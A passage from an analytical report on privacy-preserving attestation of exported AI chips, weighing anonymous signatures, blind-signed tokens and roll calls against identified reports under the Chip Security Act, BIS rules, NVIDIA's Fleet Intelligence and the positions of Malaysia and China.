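A website operator also has a different aim from an export enforcer. The operator wants to keep out false devices, so it can reject any that fail attestation and ignore those that never visit. An enforcer is concerned with the chips that don't report, so it needs to count those that do and trace the rest. Batch keys help with neither task, because every chip in a batch signs with the same key.

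| Method | Can it count devices? | Can it revoke one device? | Who could link a report to a device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch key | No | No, only the batch | Nobody, from the signature |
| DAA or EPID | Yes, with a shared basename | Yes, with suitable revocation data | Nobody, while the secret stays in the chip |
| Temporary certificates | Yes, if the intermediary limits them | Yes, at renewal | The intermediary, with the verifier's help |
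| Blind-signed tokens | Yes, if the signer limits them | Yes, at the next token | Nobody, from the token |
| Per-device certificates | Yes | Yes | Any verifier |

AI chips belong mostly to companies, and organisations often want to identify their own machines, as Intel's customers and the users of enterprise attestation show. But they may not want competitors or foreign governments to identify those machines. The web standard has separate rules for enterprise attestation, and a similar separation could work for AI chips. A GPU could keep giving ordinary attestations to its owner and its cloud customers, and give anonymous ones to a regulator.

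Blind-signed tokens could provide the anonymous kind without any change to the GPU:

1. Once a quarter, the GPU sends an ordinary report to an attestation service such as NVIDIA's, and its host adds a blinded token.
2. The service checks the report and confirms that this GPU has not yet had a token that quarter.
3. It signs the blinded token with a key reserved for the export licence that covers the GPU.
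4. The host removes the blinding and sends the token to the regulator, which counts the different tokens it receives under each licence.

The regulator would learn how many chips had passed under a licence but not which ones. The service could refuse a token to any chip on a list of diverted serial numbers. The separate keys would stop operators from buying spare tokens from one another, though GPUs under a small licence would be less anonymous because there would be few of them.

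With tokens, the regulator would lose the direct evidence from the chip that DAA provides. A GPU produces a DAA signature using its own secret, whereas a token shows only that the service reported that a GPU passed. The service could sign tokens for chips that don't exist, much as a dishonest DAA issuer could certify false chips. It would also see every GPU's full report, which some operators might accept because NVIDIA already sees such reports through Fleet Intelligence. An operator that wanted to hide its fleet from NVIDIA would still need DAA, a zero-knowledge proof or a service run by someone else.

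## What an auditor loses, and whether export enforcement needs each chip's identity

Blind-signed tokens and anonymous signatures withhold the chips' identities from the regulator. An auditor needs those identities more for some tasks than for others.

### Five audit tasks

Suppose an operator has an export licence for 10,000 chips, and an auditor keeps the chips' ordinary daily attestations. The auditor can match each report to a sale if the manufacturer records which device key went to which buyer. When a chip goes missing, the same records identify its buyer. On a visit to the data centre, the auditor can check that a particular chip's reports come from a particular machine. If a firmware version later proves faulty, the auditor can look up which chips ran it and for how long. An enforcer can also show a court a signature from a known chip.

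The table's property-based column covers the case where the chip still signs with its device key, so the report hides only the configuration. In a roll call, each chip that is present reports its identity, which reveals the missing ones by elimination.

| Task | Anonymous reports (DAA) | Property-based reports | Aggregate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a chip to its sales record | Added step: open the report, or ask the chip to identify itself | Survives | Fails, though totals can still match |
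| Trace a missing chip to its buyer | Added step: a roll call | Survives | Added step: a roll call |
| Inspect the physical chip | Added step: ask the chip for its pseudonym | Survives | Added step: the operator opens the site's commitment |
| Re-examine old records when firmware proves faulty | Survives for counting the affected chips, but naming them takes an added step | Added step if the host kept the right data, otherwise fails | Fails, unless the operator kept the underlying reports |
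| Present evidence in court | Added step: an opening that the defence can check | Survives, with evidence from the certifier | Survives for a shortfall, fails for any particular chip |

Inspection is fairly easy under any of these schemes, because the auditor has the chip at hand. Someone could move a serial-number label to another machine, so the auditor should have the chip sign a fresh random number with its device key. To find the chip's anonymous reports, the auditor can also obtain its pseudonym under the current basename. This identifies the chip's reports from the current quarter but leaves those from earlier quarters anonymous.

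Faulty firmware is harder to deal with. If version 4 has a flaw, an archive of property-based reports shows only that every chip ran approved firmware, not which ones ran version 4. In the protocols that use a commitment, the host could keep each commitment's random number and use it later to show the auditor which version the chip had run. At 32 bytes each, the random numbers for five years of daily reports from 10,000 chips would need about 600 megabytes. An operator might claim to have lost the numbers for chips whose firmware version it wanted to hide, so its licence would have to treat a lost number as a violation.

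With a zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary report, the host still has the original report. If each proof includes a commitment to that report, the operator can later show the auditor the report behind any proof.

In court, an enforcer could use a DAA signature to show that some certified chip had signed, but not that the defendant's chip had. Opening the signature would identify the chip that signed, and the defendant's expert could check the authorities' proofs that they had used the correct key shares.

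### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips, had not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July.

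Eastland reports in Business Standard that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks said that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and that the Act had changed very little. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of the same endorsement. The negotiators had not yet released the final bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

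Successive drafts have become less specific about location. The bill that U.S. senators introduced in May 2025 would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that implements location verification. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August required only a mechanism that "permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which one of the Act's sponsors proposed in June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026), would require a mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other destination that the Secretary of Commerce names.

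Huizenga's text permits several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks that time messages from a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not reached a destination of concern.

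The company statements that the text calls "attestations" are the company's word, not signed evidence from a chip. A US-headquartered company that relies on them must keep secure control of its chips throughout their use, repair and disposal.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are periodic rather than random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound whether or not the chips are anonymous. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit could borrow chips to reach the expected count, but the borrowed chips would not have the right serial numbers.

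### Whether anonymous reports would satisfy the Act

Huizenga's text of the Act is looser than The Standard's description, which says chipmakers must track the location of advanced processors. None of the text's mechanisms requires a chip to identify itself in routine reports. A company could use an anonymous count to support its statement that it can account for all its chips. An anonymous location check could also qualify if the replies used pseudonyms. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A proof that revealed only the country would meet that aim.

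The final regulations may require someone to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but they must first allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An operator could report that 300 chips were unconfirmed before knowing which ones.

The text also gives designers of anonymous schemes some encouragement. The Secretary must explain how the regulations would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and must be flexible if those laws call for new approaches. For any stricter mechanisms in later years, the Secretary must prioritise reducing confidentiality risks.

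One clause, however, lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing it. If the Commerce Department used this power fully, companies would have to give it the information that anonymous signatures were meant to hide. Anonymity would still protect operators from competitors and whoever ran the landmarks.

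Supporters of an earlier draft expected a more limited flow of data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text allows that arrangement but does not require it, so the Act could work without each chip's identity only if the Commerce Department chose to run it that way.

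Huizenga's text might narrow the choice of cryptography, because it does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Blind-signed tokens and proofs over existing reports would fit this limit better than a version of DAA that needed new circuits.

Bill Foster, another of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The licence would be checked before the GPU could connect. Even this check would not strictly require a serial number, because a chip could prove anonymously that it held a current licence, much as it would with a short-lived certificate.

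### Rules about the customer

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access depends on who a data centre's customers are, which no chip can attest. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it is expected to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other restricted countries, and coverage depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

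The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. An operator with 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit by renting 8 per cent of them to one such customer, without moving any chips or causing any attestation to fail. The rule also covers this case, by requiring a data centre to obtain authorisation if it starts providing such access after its chips arrive.

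BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this a duty to know the customer's customer. It adds that BIS considers such access to have been illegal since 2023, so an investigator may want several years of customer records.

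An operator could publish an aggregate proof that fewer than 750 of its chips served restricted customers. But the operator would use its own records to determine which chips to include, and a customer could hide behind a shell company. A list of serial numbers would have the same weaknesses. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. An enforcer of this rule therefore has little reason to prefer identified reports over anonymous ones.

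The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with some exceptions. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable. Chip counts and location checks would be more useful here, because a licence could specify both a quantity and a country.

### How smuggling cases come to light

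Estimates of smuggling cover different periods and different chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. CSIS cites analysts who estimate that more than a million of NVIDIA's deliberately downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

Much of the chip smuggling seems to happen in large batches. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips. A loss that large would be easy to see in an operator's count if the chips were enrolled in the scheme before they disappeared.

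Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. It also mentions a November 2025 case about chips that went through Thailand and Malaysia. The article does not explain how investigators discovered either scheme.

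The settlements in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describe the evidence in more detail, though they concern other technology. Bosch disclosed its own unlicensed sales to Huawei and agreed to a $36 million penalty. Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, admitted selling to a Chinese military university that bought under another name. Cadence had reason to know who the buyer was, because some of the equipment was on the university's campus and the named customer shared staff with the university. Knowing the equipment's precise location would have helped only if someone had also recognised the campus.

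None of these accounts credits a device that reported its own identity or location. This is only weak evidence that investigators could do without such reports, because they have not had any for AI chips. Smuggling that leaves no paper trail and involves no unhappy insider is also less likely to appear in a list of successful cases.

US lawmakers expect insiders to remain important. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. A credible tip would trigger an investigation within 60 days. Someone who knows enough to report a smuggling scheme will often know the names of the companies involved.

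### The argument for names

An enforcer might argue for identified reports like this:

1. Enforcement must detect that chips have gone missing.
2. To act on this, the enforcer must name the chips and the people responsible.
3. Only the chips' routine reports can supply the names.
4. Routine reports must therefore identify each chip.

Detecting diversion requires only chip counts and locations. An anonymous count would reveal a shortfall of 300 chips as soon as identified reports would, and location checks can show whether the remaining chips are in the permitted country.

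Only some remedies require identifying individual chips. BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, twice the value of its illegal shipments, the maximum the law allows. The same calculation for 300 chips at $30,000 each gives $18 million, and it requires only the number of chips and their price. Under Huizenga's text, breaking a regulation made under the Act would count as a violation of the main US export control law. If the Commerce Department required operators to account for every chip, it could penalise an operator for a shortfall without knowing which chips were missing. It would still need to know which ones to recover them or prosecute the smugglers.

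The argument fails because routine reports are not the only source of those names. Sales records already list the serial numbers and the first buyer. Inspectors can read a serial number from a machine, and a tip may name the seller.

Customs officers can identify a seized chip by its device key. They can also trace its past reports, because the chip still contains the secret behind its pseudonyms. They could have the chip compute its pseudonym under each old basename, then search the regulator's archive for matches. If they found a matching report sent from Singapore a week after they had seized the chip elsewhere, someone must have extracted its secret and faked the report. The search would not work if the operator had contributed part of the secret to protect itself from the manufacturer and refused to hand over that part.

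### Tracing by elimination

A regulator that finds a shortfall can identify the missing chips without opening any anonymous reports:

1. The regulator sends the operator a fresh random number and sets a deadline.
2. Every chip the operator still has signs the number with its device key.
3. The regulator checks the signatures and crosses those chips off the list in the export documents.
4. An inspector examines any chips that cannot sign, such as broken ones and those still in boxes.
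5. The serial numbers left on the list belong to the missing chips.

The regulator would learn that 9,700 particular chips were present on one date, which it could mostly have guessed from the licence. Unlike opening the anonymous reports, the roll call would not reveal what those chips had reported before, because its signatures contain no pseudonyms.

The regulator could make the roll call smaller if each certificate named the consignment in which the chip was sold. Suppose the 10,000 chips came in ten consignments of 1,000, and all 300 missing chips came from one of them. The quarterly count would show 700 chips in that consignment and 1,000 in each of the others. The regulator would then have to identify only those 700, and the other 9,000 would stay anonymous. But every chip's anonymity set would shrink from 10,000 to 1,000 all year round.

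A smuggled chip could answer a roll call over the internet from another country, so the regulator would have to combine the roll call with a location check or an inspection, as it would with ordinary daily attestations. An operator could also blame the whole shortfall on breakdowns. But if it replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year because of faults, the rate in the study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, it would lose about 11 chips in a quarter. It would have trouble explaining the loss of 300, especially if its licence required it to keep broken chips for inspection.

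### The case for identifying every chip

A roll call depends on the suspected operator's cooperation. The operator may delay while the chips are moved further away, or its government may forbid it to reply. Identified reports are already in the archive when suspicion arises, and the operator sent them before it had any reason to obstruct the investigation, so the enforcer can start looking for 300 particular serial numbers the same day.

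Chip identities can also reveal patterns that a count can miss. If an operator's fleet loses five chips a month, each loss may look like a breakdown. The serial numbers might show that every missing chip came through the same reseller, or that other resellers' customers were losing chips in the same way. Without serial numbers, the regulator would have to order a roll call to find this out, and the losses might seem too small to justify one.

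Resellers further strengthen the case for identifying each chip. Before a chip reaches a data centre, there may be no fleet to count or operator to question. An investigator who finds the chip in the wrong country needs to know who last held it, and a sales record that ends with the first distributor will not show that.

The loss of privacy may also be modest, because the reports concern companies and their machines. According to Eastland, NVIDIA is making some foreign cloud companies adopt Fleet Intelligence, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. An operator that already gives NVIDIA this information would be adding one recipient.

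### The case for counting first

A missing chip usually sends no report, so identified attestation does not directly show which chip is missing either. The regulator lists the chips that reported and checks which ones are missing. This is also tracing by elimination, but the regulator does it every day for every chip instead of once after a shortfall. Over a year with no diversion, 10,000 chips would send about 3.6 million identified reports, none of which would help find a smuggler.

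Many of the gaps would have innocent causes. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection, so a missing signal does not reliably indicate diversion. If a different 3 per cent of a fleet were offline each day, the regulator would receive the identities of 300 chips a day and would have to wait to see which came back online. It would have to wait about as long if the reports were anonymous.

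A daily archive of chip identities, firmware versions and network addresses is valuable to anyone who steals it, and host states may refuse to let their operators contribute to it. If a state refuses identified reports but allows anonymous ones, anonymous reports from the whole country are more useful to an enforcer than no reports.

The choice between the two positions depends on how long an enforcer can wait to learn the chips' identities. For a licensed data centre with a known operator, a roll call within two or three days would probably be fast enough, because the enforcer would see the shortfall at once. The licence would have to set that deadline and make missing it a violation. A government that expects the host state to block roll calls has good reason to insist on reports that identify each chip, if it can get them.

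Checks need to identify each chip while it passes through resellers, but not after it reaches its destination. A chip must identify itself once to join an anonymous scheme, so the issuer could refuse to enrol it until the licensed buyer confirmed its arrival. If a chip failed to join by an agreed date, investigators would have its identity and sales record to work from.

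## What cloud customers and host states have accepted

Anonymous reports would help an enforcer most where operators or their governments refuse identified ones. Nobody has offered operators of AI chips an anonymous scheme, so the evidence of what they will tolerate comes from ordinary monitoring and inspection.

### From an optional service to a requirement

NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor how well their GPUs were running, and joining was voluntary. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in early October 2026, the company avoided the question, saying that the known diversion was insignificant.

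On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs when BIS, the US export-control agency, audits them. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company had developed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

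NVIDIA left most of the terms out of its announcement. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody outside NVIDIA knows when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA hasn't explained how an audit will check location. The choice of generations matters because Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation on Hopper GPUs. A neocloud with only Hoppers could install the software as required and still have no chip-signed evidence to give an auditor.

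NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Operators enrolled these GPUs before the requirement, so they presumably found the monitoring useful, or at least tolerable, but those who volunteered first probably minded it least. The GPUs are also only about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, on Epoch AI's estimate, and NVIDIA hasn't said how many belong to foreign neoclouds. By comparison, a single campus that the neocloud Firmus is building in Indonesia is due to house 170,000 NVIDIA accelerators, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

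### Why operators find it hard to refuse

An early response came from International Computer Concepts, a US hardware seller with a hub in Malaysia. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He was less happy about the new US licence rules, which he feared could end up "vilifying an entire region" and which put customers who had already passed screening through another round of checks. He was willing to accept monitoring in exchange for chips, and didn't object to what it would disclose.

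NVIDIA guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue on their GPUs, according to NDTV Profit, which cites a Goldman Sachs research note. If a neocloud can't rent out all its capacity, NVIDIA covers the shortfall, and in return it takes a share of revenue above a threshold. Firmus and the Australian company Sharon AI were among the first to sign such deals. A company with one can hardly hide from NVIDIA how much of its fleet is in use, because the payments depend on it, but it could still want to hide this from BIS or competitors.

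Buyers of NVIDIA's high-end servers already accept more intrusive checks. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) reports that they must take part in inspections and certify how and where they will use the machines. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang testified that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after the company blocked some inspections of its shipments. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling.

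These inspections reveal the site and serial numbers to NVIDIA, and they don't always work. GZERO Media reports that NVIDIA and its partners often leave them to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. In one US case, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from real ones. Signed evidence would make this harder, because removing a chip's label doesn't remove its device key. If an inspector asked for a signature, a dummy server couldn't provide one unless it relayed the request to a real GPU elsewhere. An operator that has agreed to the inspection loses almost no further privacy by giving that signature.

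### What operators promise their customers

A cloud company's customers may object even if the company doesn't. Some neoclouds sell themselves as "sovereign" providers. An analyst at the research firm Gartner, quoted in IT-Online's *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026), says these companies guarantee by contract that some or all of a customer's data, operations and governance will stay within national borders, out of reach of foreign legal claims. Gartner expects neoclouds of all kinds to have 20 per cent of a $267 billion annual market by 2030.

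Fleet Intelligence sends utilisation, power readings and network addresses to a service run by a US company, and US courts can order that company to hand them over. This may break a sovereign provider's guarantee, depending on how the contract defines operations. An operator might satisfy both sides if NVIDIA let it keep the telemetry in local files and send only integrity results abroad. An anonymous signature on those results would then remove most of the remaining exposure. If the telemetry still left the country, anonymous signatures would do little to protect the customer.

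Contracts also limit disclosure in Malaysia. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) that most data-centre operators there are bound by confidentiality agreements with clients. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other people's machines, may not know who is using the chips. Tan thinks the first priority should be a secure and confidential way to report which facilities are affected without exposing commercially sensitive information.

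This comes close to a request for privacy-preserving oversight, but not for anonymous chips, because Tan wants the authorities to know which building is affected. An aggregate proof for a named site would fit better than DAA for unnamed chips, but it would have to rely on the operator's records of its customers, and colocation companies may not have such records.

### Malaysia wants more information

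Malaysia's government has complained that it knows too little about the chips on its territory. It is planning a law that would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations and number of GPUs, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later said the requirement would apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls. The digital ministry expected to present the bill to parliament in 2027.

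On 1 December, Johari told Malaysia's parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips", he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials want the names to create records in a public registry and monitor whether anyone ships the equipment on. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that he has also called on NVIDIA to be open about its buyers, and that Malaysia has 117 data centres, at least 55 of them in operation.

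The Malaysian government is firmer about its freedom to do business with China. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that on the same day the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, rejected any condition that would stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. That business may be large, since ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI computing power through the cloud loophole that the new US rule is meant to close. Hiding a chip's serial number would not settle a dispute over who may rent the chip.

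A scheme that hid chips from everyone would therefore give Malaysia less than it wants. It might prefer a GPU to send two kinds of report:

1. An identified report goes to Malaysia's own regulator, which can compare it with import records.
2. An anonymous report, signed with DAA under a quarterly basename, goes to BIS.

BIS could check the signatures and count the chips itself rather than trust a total from Malaysia. Only Malaysia would have an inventory identifying each chip, apart from any records the manufacturer and exporters kept. Employer-issued security keys already work similarly.

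Other governments in the region have acted against suspected smuggling under their own laws. Taiwan charged several people in August 2026 with smuggling 74 servers to China, according to GZERO Media, and Transformer reported in 2025 that Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chip smuggling. These prosecutions show that both governments will pursue smuggling at home, but not whether either would let chips on its territory report to a foreign government.

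### China's suspicion of hidden functions

China reacted to proposals for chip tracking before NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or get data out of it. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors.

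The accusation may have been partly a bargaining move in a trade dispute. Even so, an anonymous signature could not have answered it, because the regulator was asking whether the chip did anything its maker had not disclosed, and a signature from that same chip is poor evidence that it did not.

### The dispute in the United States

American trade associations have opposed the Chip Security Act partly by arguing that foreign buyers would react as China did. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. ITI (2025), which represents technology companies, predicted that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as free of tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip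 Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that US control over American AI technology is deepening.

NVIDIA's conduct has weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Two and a half weeks after the report appeared, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify location. This doesn't quite contradict the Semiconductor Industry Association, which objected to mechanisms on the chip, because Fleet Intelligence runs on the host.

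Supporters of tracking expect it to increase buyers' trust. In a letter released by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), two lead sponsors of the Act argue that better safeguards would let American companies sell with "greater peace of mind" and open new markets. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the Act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they might gain business from it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says chips already transmit telemetry about temperature and power use, so adding location would need little technical change. The engineering point is fair, but someone worried about privacy could use the same fact to argue for sending less telemetry.

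Neither side has shown how buyers would behave. ITI's warning is a prediction by an association whose members sell technology, and the sponsors' hope for new markets is also untested. Malaysia and the neoclouds have so far reacted to a supplier they can't easily replace, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if a Chinese chip of similar quality were available.

### Four objections

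The complaints about chip attestation fall into four groups, and cryptography helps with them very unevenly.

| Objection | What privacy-preserving schemes can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| It exposes a chip's identity and location | Hide which chip reported, and name only a country or region | Network addresses, timing and countries with few operators |
| It exposes what customers are doing | Prove a stated property or total without sending telemetry | What the machine's operator can see for itself |
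| It adds code that someone could attack | Very little, and they add code of their own | Flaws in the chip, the host software and the proof software |
| It gives a foreign government leverage | Hide an inventory that the government could use | Control over supply, certificates and firmware updates |

The third objection applies to any program that runs on every server in a fleet and connects to an outside service. Publishing the agent's code, as NVIDIA has done, lets operators look for flaws. Privacy features would give them more to check. Blind-signed tokens add the least, while DAA adds code to the most protected part of the GPU and zero-knowledge proofs add complex software on the host.

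Legal limits may do more than cryptography to answer the fourth objection. CSIS reports that a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited any feature that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. A foreign buyer would still have to trust the United States not to change the law, and Foster already plans a stricter law.

Some privacy schemes could increase a foreign government's leverage. Suppose all the chips in a country hold anonymous certificates that last three months, and the issuer is an American company. If the US government ordered the company to stop renewing them, every chip there would fail attestation within three months, and the chips' owners could lose cloud customers who check attestations. The issuer would need to know only which licence each chip belonged to, not where it was or what it was doing. Longer-lived certificates would give the issuer less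 power, but would also make it harder to revoke the certificates of diverted chips.

### When rival states distrust the manufacturer

These problems are worse between rivals. Suppose states A and B agree to limit how many AI chips each one runs, and a company in A makes all the chips. B could stop the company from recognising B's chips by contributing part of each chip's secret, as described earlier, but the company would still write the firmware and hold the root key.

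B also has to check A's chips, and anonymity doesn't help it do that. A could have its company make 50,000 chips that never enter the scheme. Those chips would send no reports, so the count of A's chips would look correct. B can't make chips outside the scheme as easily, so the same cryptography would constrain B much more than A.

The two states could each run an issuer and accept only reports that prove both issuers certified the same secret. Neither state alone could then pass off a nonexistent chip as real. But either could still refuse to certify the other's chips, and B would still rely on circuits that A's company designed.

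The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-proof enclosure proposed by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, could reduce that reliance. Its design would be open source so that experts from both states could examine it. The companion report on international security describes agreements in which the devices only provide evidence that each side is complying, and others in which they also enforce rules that the parties update with signed messages.

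B would still have to confirm that the devices it received matched the published design. It could choose some at random and take them apart. If 1 per cent had a hidden extra circuit, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At $30,000 a device, the sample would cost $9 million. If A had altered only ten devices out of 100,000, the same sample would have about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Sampling therefore protects a count of chips fairly well, since ten false devices hardly affect it, but it protects poorly against a few devices placed to spy on one laboratory. Finding an extra circuit in a modern chip is also difficult.

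Other proposals rely less on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This suits states with little trust in each other's hardware, but inspectors would learn where the data centres are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A manufacturer that corrupted its chips would defeat only some of the six approaches.

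*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Existing hardware could be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need heavy investment in new verification equipment.

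In all of these approaches, a state gains confidence from equipment it can examine or from people it has sent. Cryptography could then limit what they disclose. A monitoring device that both states helped build could release a yes or no without revealing its measurements. An anonymous signature under the other side's root key would be a much weaker basis for an agreement between rivals.

### Whether acceptance would last

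On one reading of this evidence, privacy isn't needed. Buyers want scarce chips badly enough to accept serial numbers, location checks and inspections. Operators voluntarily enrolled 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, a hardware seller offered to adopt it in return for approvals, and Malaysia asked for more disclosure. An anonymous scheme would take years to build and would slow investigations.

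The other reading is that operators and governments that accept monitoring because they have no choice will drop it when they get one. NVIDIA's power over neoclouds depends on demand for its chips. Malaysia has similar reasons to comply for now, since data centres made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. If chips became plentiful, or a rival supplier required less monitoring, operators could leave. A reluctant operator might also claim to comply while installing the agent on only some of its machines. Anonymity might remove one reason to leave, but it wouldn't stop an operator from keeping some chips out of the monitoring.

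For neoclouds, the first reading fits the evidence better so far. But that evidence covers only the first days of a requirement whose terms are mostly unknown, and there is no published case yet of an operator giving Fleet Intelligence data to BIS in an audit. The second reading is more persuasive for states, which can forbid their operators to report and can pay for an alternative supplier.

Privacy would not necessarily keep those states in the scheme. Malaysia complains about missing information and limits on Chinese business, and China complained about hidden functions. An anonymous signature addresses none of these complaints. Customers of sovereign clouds, whose providers have promised to keep their operations out of foreign control, have the clearest reason to want such a signature, but they have less say in export policy than the chipmaker or the governments.
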